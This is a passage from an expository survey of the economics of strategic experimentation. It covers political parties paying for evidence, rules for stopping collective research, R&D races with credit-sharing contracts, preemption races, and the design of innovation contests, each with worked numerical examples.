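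Klein and Rady suggest that an adversarial arrangement may suit medical research or the courts, where society cares greatly about finding the truth. The players are guaranteed to find it only if one of the two sides must be right. If the disease might instead have a genetic cause, Ann's failures still make Ben more confident in his own theory, but they also make it less likely that either theory is right. The players then always have some chance of giving up without an answer. In the equilibria Klein and Rady construct for this case, that chance is the same as under a planner.

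The model also leaves out the most obvious conflict in a courtroom, which is that one side loses if the other wins. Neither Ann nor Ben cares whether the other succeeds.

### Two parties pay for evidence

In Gul and Pesendorfer (2012), *The War of Information*, two political parties with opposing interests pay for evidence, which arrives as Brownian news, before voters choose between them. Zhou (2023), in *Collective Sampling*, gives a short way to solve the model. Voters' belief p that party 1 is the better choice starts at 1/2, and they choose party 1 if p ends above 1/2. A party gets 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses.

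The party that is behind pays for the evidence, because the leader would win if the campaign ended now and further news can only hurt it. The trailing party either pays to continue or gives up and loses. Party 1 pays c₁ per unit of time when p is below 1/2 and gives up when p falls to a lower bound g. Party 2 pays c₂ per unit of time when p is above 1/2 and gives up when p rises to an upper bound G.

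Zhou's method replaces the choice of when to stop with a choice of final beliefs. Because the belief is a martingale, a campaign that starts at 1/2 ends at G with probability (1/2 − g)/(G − g) and at g otherwise. The expected cost also depends only on where the campaign ends. With a signal-to-noise ratio of ρ, define

T(p) = (2/ρ)(2p − 1)·ln[p/(1 − p)].

The average of T over the two final beliefs is the expected length of the campaign. The part that comes from g is the expected time for which party 1 is behind, and the part that comes from G is the expected time for which party 2 is. The parties' expected payoffs are therefore

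U₁ = [(1/2 − g) − (G − 1/2)·c₁T(g)]/(G − g),

U₂ = [(G − 1/2) − (1/2 − g)·c₂T(G)]/(G − g).

Party 1 chooses g to maximise U₁ for a given G, and party 2 chooses G to maximise U₂ for a given g. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

c₁[−(G − g)T′(g) − T(g)] = 1 and c₂[(G − g)T′(G) − T(G)] = 1.

These equations have a single solution. For ρ = 1, it gives:

| Cost to party 1 | Cost to party 2 | g | G | Party 1 wins | Voters choose the better party |
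|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.151 | 0.849 | 50% | 85% |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.082 | 0.835 | 56% | 87% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.092 | 0.570 | 85% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.270 | 0.607 | 68% | 65% |

When party 1's cost falls from 0.1 to 0.05, party 1 persists for longer and party 2 gives up slightly sooner. A party that is behind provides evidence in the hope of bringing the belief back to 1/2, where its rival would have to start providing evidence. Reaching 1/2 is worth 0.38 to party 2 when costs are equal, but only 0.32 when party 1's cost is lower, because party 1 then takes longer to give up. Gul and Pesendorfer describe the parties' efforts as strategic substitutes for this reason in the 2010 version of the paper.

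For voters, the two parties' efforts are complements. If one party gives up easily, the other usually wins without having to provide much evidence. In the third row, party 2 gives up at a belief of 0.57, so voters usually choose party 1 on weak evidence. Raising party 1's cost to 0.5 makes party 2 more persistent, and voters choose correctly more often. However, a higher cost for the stronger party does not always help voters. Moving from the second row to the first also raises that party's cost, but it makes voters' choices worse. In an application to court proceedings, Gul and Pesendorfer find that the best burden of proof favours the advocate with the higher cost.

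Whether the parties provide too much evidence depends on whose payoffs count. One party wins only if the other loses, so as a pair they gain nothing from the campaign. With equal costs of 0.1, they spend an average of 0.24 between them, and both would be better off if a coin toss settled the election. Voters gain because their chance of choosing correctly rises from 50 to 85 per cent. For parties and voters combined, the campaign is worth its cost only if a correct choice is worth at least 0.69 more to voters than a wrong one.

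If one party knows more than the voters, its persistence gives them evidence. Gul and Pesendorfer find that once voters' belief passes some threshold, unfavourable news no longer moves them against the informed party, because its decision to continue offsets the news. Similarly, in Dong's model, a leader's persistence keeps the follower optimistic.

### Who has the power to stop

In the election, evidence keeps coming until the trailing party gives up. Zhou shows that the outcome is the same as if research ended only when both parties agreed, since the leader is always ready to stop. A company's board, by contrast, may need a majority to end its research into an acquisition, and in some partnerships either member can end a project.

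Zhou compares such rules for players who all see the same gradual news and pay for it until the research stops. If any player can end the research, the group learns too little by its own members' standards. Continuing is worth less to each player because another may stop at the wrong moment, so each stops sooner. If everyone must agree to stop, the group never learns strictly less than the efficient amount, and it may learn too much, because a player who is ready to stop has to keep paying until the others are ready too.

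Both problems get worse when interests are more strongly opposed. Research that anyone can stop gets shorter, and research that needs unanimous consent to stop tends to get longer. Requiring a larger majority or giving a chairperson a veto over stopping also tends to increase learning.

Rivals who must all agree to stop still reveal less than they would if each had to commit to an experiment in advance. A player who expects that the others may continue the research longer than she wants has a reason to stop earlier and avoid the expense. Zhou calls this loss of control the control-sharing effect. The results assume that news arrives gradually and that players pay for time but do not discount, though Zhou adapts the method to conclusive breakthroughs.

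### A prize for the first success

In a race, players care about who succeeds as well as when. *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* adds this concern to the game of Keller and colleagues. The first breakthrough ends the game and is worth w to the winner and ℓ to each loser, on the per-unit scale. Until then, a player on the risky arm earns nothing and gives up the safe payoff s.

When the others have stopped, a player continues as long as

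λp(w − s) ≥ rs.

A planner also counts what the success does to the N − 1 losers, and continues as long as

λp[(w − s) + (N − 1)(ℓ − s)] ≥ rs.

The two conditions are the same exactly when ℓ = s, meaning that losing leaves a player as well off as the safe arm would. If losers do better than this, players have a reason to let others do the research. If losers do worse, players continue unpromising research because they fear that someone else will succeed. The requirement ℓ = s does not depend on the size of the winner's prize, but the length of the efficient search does.

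In the earlier example with five players, a success is worth 4 to the winner and 2 to each of the others, a total of 12. If a contract divides this total differently, the efficient cutoff remains 1/7, but the players' behaviour changes:

| Each loser receives | Winner receives | Players stop at | Total experimentation from a belief of 1/2 | Gain per player at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 (equal shares) | 2.4 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
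| 2 (no contract) | 4 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.027 |
| 1 (the safe payoff) | 8 | 0.14 | 1.79 | 0.179 |
| 0 (winner takes all) | 12 | about 0.09 | about 2.3 | about 0.17 |

With equal shares, all research stops at a belief of 1/2, because the person who makes the discovery gets no more than those who watched. Winner-takes-all produces too much experimentation, but the loss is small in this example because the extra research happens only after a long run of failures, and five players complete it quickly. A contract designer who is unsure of the right division would therefore do better, in this example, to risk giving the winner too much than too little.

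The contract works even if the players cannot see one another's effort. If nobody can verify who made the discovery, rewarding players according to their effort at the moment of the breakthrough also restores efficiency and requires no record of earlier effort. When breakthroughs are conclusive, such contracts achieve more than the threats that Hörner and colleagues study, which cannot lower the belief at which the group stops. The contracts work less well when players differ in skill, because a single bonus can give the right incentive to the most productive researcher but not to everyone else.

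A contract that moves money between players leaves their combined income unchanged. A patent may destroy part of the losers' income without any matching gain to the winner, and the race can then be wasteful even if players stop at the lone learner's cutoff, as in the two-player case at the start. Besanko and Wu (2013), in *The Impact of Market Structure and Learning*, study whether firms should race or cooperate. Firms that cooperate take account of the losses they would cause one another and have no reason to free-ride. Competition can replace cooperation only to the extent that the fear of losing happens to offset free-riding.

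Free-riding can persist under a winner-takes-all rule if the research has several stages. Dosis and Muthoo (2019), in *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition*, study a two-stage race between firms that do not know whether the project is viable. If the product's value is relatively low, the firms stop at the efficient time but may experiment too intensively before then. If its value is relatively high, free-riding may make them experiment less and stop too early. A fall in the product's value can therefore increase experimentation.

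### Being first or being right

Fear of losing prolongs research when the prize goes to whoever makes the discovery, but shortens it when players can claim the prize without finishing their research. A car maker, for example, may start mass production of a self-driving car before it knows that the technology works.

*Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022) adds such a race to Wald's problem. Two players pay for information about a state that is high or low, and each then makes one irreversible choice between a safe and a risky action. The risky action has a payoff only in the high state, and the payoff is larger for the first player who takes it. Players can receive conclusive good or bad news. Bad news arrives faster, so a player becomes more optimistic while there is no news. Neither player sees the other's news or actions, so they cannot free-ride.

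Suppose that the risky action loses 1 in the low state, that a breakdown reveals the low state at rate 1, and that information costs 0.1 per unit of time. Like the doctor who follows a favourable source, a player without a rival waits until the expected benefit of more evidence falls to its cost, which happens when the player's belief in the high state reaches 0.90. If a rival might act first, and this risk lowers the player's expected payoff by another 0.20 per unit of time, the player acts at 0.70 and is wrong in 30 per cent of such cases instead of 10 per cent.

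This second cost depends on the rival's plan, so the outcome is hard to predict. If Ann knew exactly when Ben would act, she could act just before him, and he could reason the same way about her. Bai shows that fairly pessimistic players therefore gather information for a while and then stop at random. Early on, each expects the other to continue, so both are more willing to learn. As they grow more optimistic, the risk that the other will act rises, and each comes to care more about acting first than about being right.

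More optimistic players may not learn at all. In one equilibrium, they immediately choose at random between the safe and the risky action. This equilibrium exists even if information is free, because a player who waits still risks being second. For very pessimistic players, the research would take so long that it is worthwhile for one player but not for two, so one may leave at once while the other investigates.

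### When a rival leaves

In Bai's model a player cannot tell whether the rival is still in the race. If the players can see each other leave, an exit may reveal bad news that the rival had kept private.

Suppose two firms, Ann and Ben, each start with a belief of 1/2 that a project is good and receive a private signal that is right 80 per cent of the time. Ann's signal is good. A long period without a success then cuts the odds that the project is good to one-eighth of what the signals alone would imply. If Ben is still in the race and only a firm with a good signal would have stayed so long, Ann's belief is 0.67. If Ben leaves and she concludes that his signal was bad, her belief drops to 0.11, and she will probably leave too. Moscarini and Squintani (2010), in *Competitive Experimentation with Private Information*, call this the "survivor's curse". It can make two firms leave a winner-takes-all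 race almost simultaneously, even if their costs and potential gains are quite different.

Hidden exits can also lengthen learning. Bai describes a model by Bobtcheff and colleagues (2021) in which players always see a rival invest but may not see a rival leave. A firm that is about to invest has to consider why its rival has not invested. The rival may be slower, or it may have found bad news and left. Because of the second possibility, the firm gathers more evidence before it invests. By contrast, rivalry shortens learning in Bai's own model, where nobody can see an investment.

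Players can also gain by leaving the risky arm first if the safe arm doesn't have room for everyone. *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* cites a model by Thomas (2021) in which only one player can use the safe option. In the conclusive-breakthrough example, suppose Ann and Ben share a belief of 0.40 and the move to the safe arm is final. A lone learner who could always move to the safe arm would expect 1.025 from continuing to experiment, and so would continue. But if Ben takes the only safe place, Ann has to stay on the risky arm, which is worth 0.80 to her on average, whereas she can secure 1 by moving first. She may therefore stop experimenting too early because she fears losing the safe place, while whoever moves second has to experiment for longer than they would like.

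### Sharing a prize and hiding successes

The organiser of an innovation contest can choose how to divide the prize and what contestants learn about each other. According to *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2017) compare contests that announce the first success and give the winner the whole prize with contests that hide successes and share the prize equally. The organiser in their model wants to maximise the chance of a breakthrough, whether or not the effort is socially worthwhile.

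Consider two contestants who start with a belief of 1/2 that the innovation is feasible. If it is, each succeeds at rate 1 while working. Work costs 1 per unit of time, the prize is 5, and nobody discounts. The chance that the contest finds a feasible innovation is then:

| | Successes are public | Successes are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 75% | 69% |
| Equal shares among those who succeed | at most 33% | 84% |

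In the public winner-takes-all contest, both contestants work until the belief falls to 0.20, where the chance of success is just worth the effort. Because they see each other's failures, they become pessimistic sooner. Hiding the results removes this discouragement, but under winner-takes-all a contestant may then be discouraged by the possibility that the rival has already won the prize.

Sharing solves this second problem, since a late success still earns something. In the hidden equal-sharing contest, each contestant works for 0.92 units of time. By the end, a contestant who has had no success puts the probability that the innovation is feasible at 0.29 and expects a success to earn 3.5 on average, which is just enough to cover the cost of effort. Sharing the prize without hiding results works badly, because each contestant can wait for the other to prove that the innovation is feasible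 and then work for half of the prize.

A public winner-takes-all contest sometimes does better than a hidden equal-sharing one. If the starting belief is 0.99 and the prize is only 1.43, the public contest finds a feasible innovation 98 per cent of the time and the hidden contest 81 per cent. Hiding failures gains little because the contestants are already confident, and half of such a small prize does not cover the cost of a success. An organiser should therefore share the prize and hide successes if the main danger is that contestants become discouraged, and run a public winner-takes-all contest if the main danger is that the prize is too small.

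### Too much or too little

| Arrangement | Experimentation compared with the efficient amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two opposite risky arms, low stakes | efficient | neither player's failures can bring the other in |
| Two opposite risky arms, higher stakes | the truth always comes out, but sometimes too slowly | one player is always willing to experiment, and the other may free-ride |
| Two parties pay to persuade voters | too much for the parties; for society, it depends on the value of a correct choice | the parties compete for a fixed prize, while voters gain from the evidence |
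| Any player can stop the research | too little | others may stop at the wrong moment, so continuing is worth less |
| All players must agree to stop | never strictly less, possibly too much | the least satisfied player keeps the research going |
| Race in which losers do better than on the safe arm | too little | players wait for others to succeed |
| Race in which losers do worse than on the safe arm | too much | players fear that others will succeed |
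| Race to take an irreversible action | less than a player without a rival would choose | waiting carries the danger of being second |
| Room for only one player on the safe arm | can be too little for the first to leave and too much for the second | players hurry to take the safe place |
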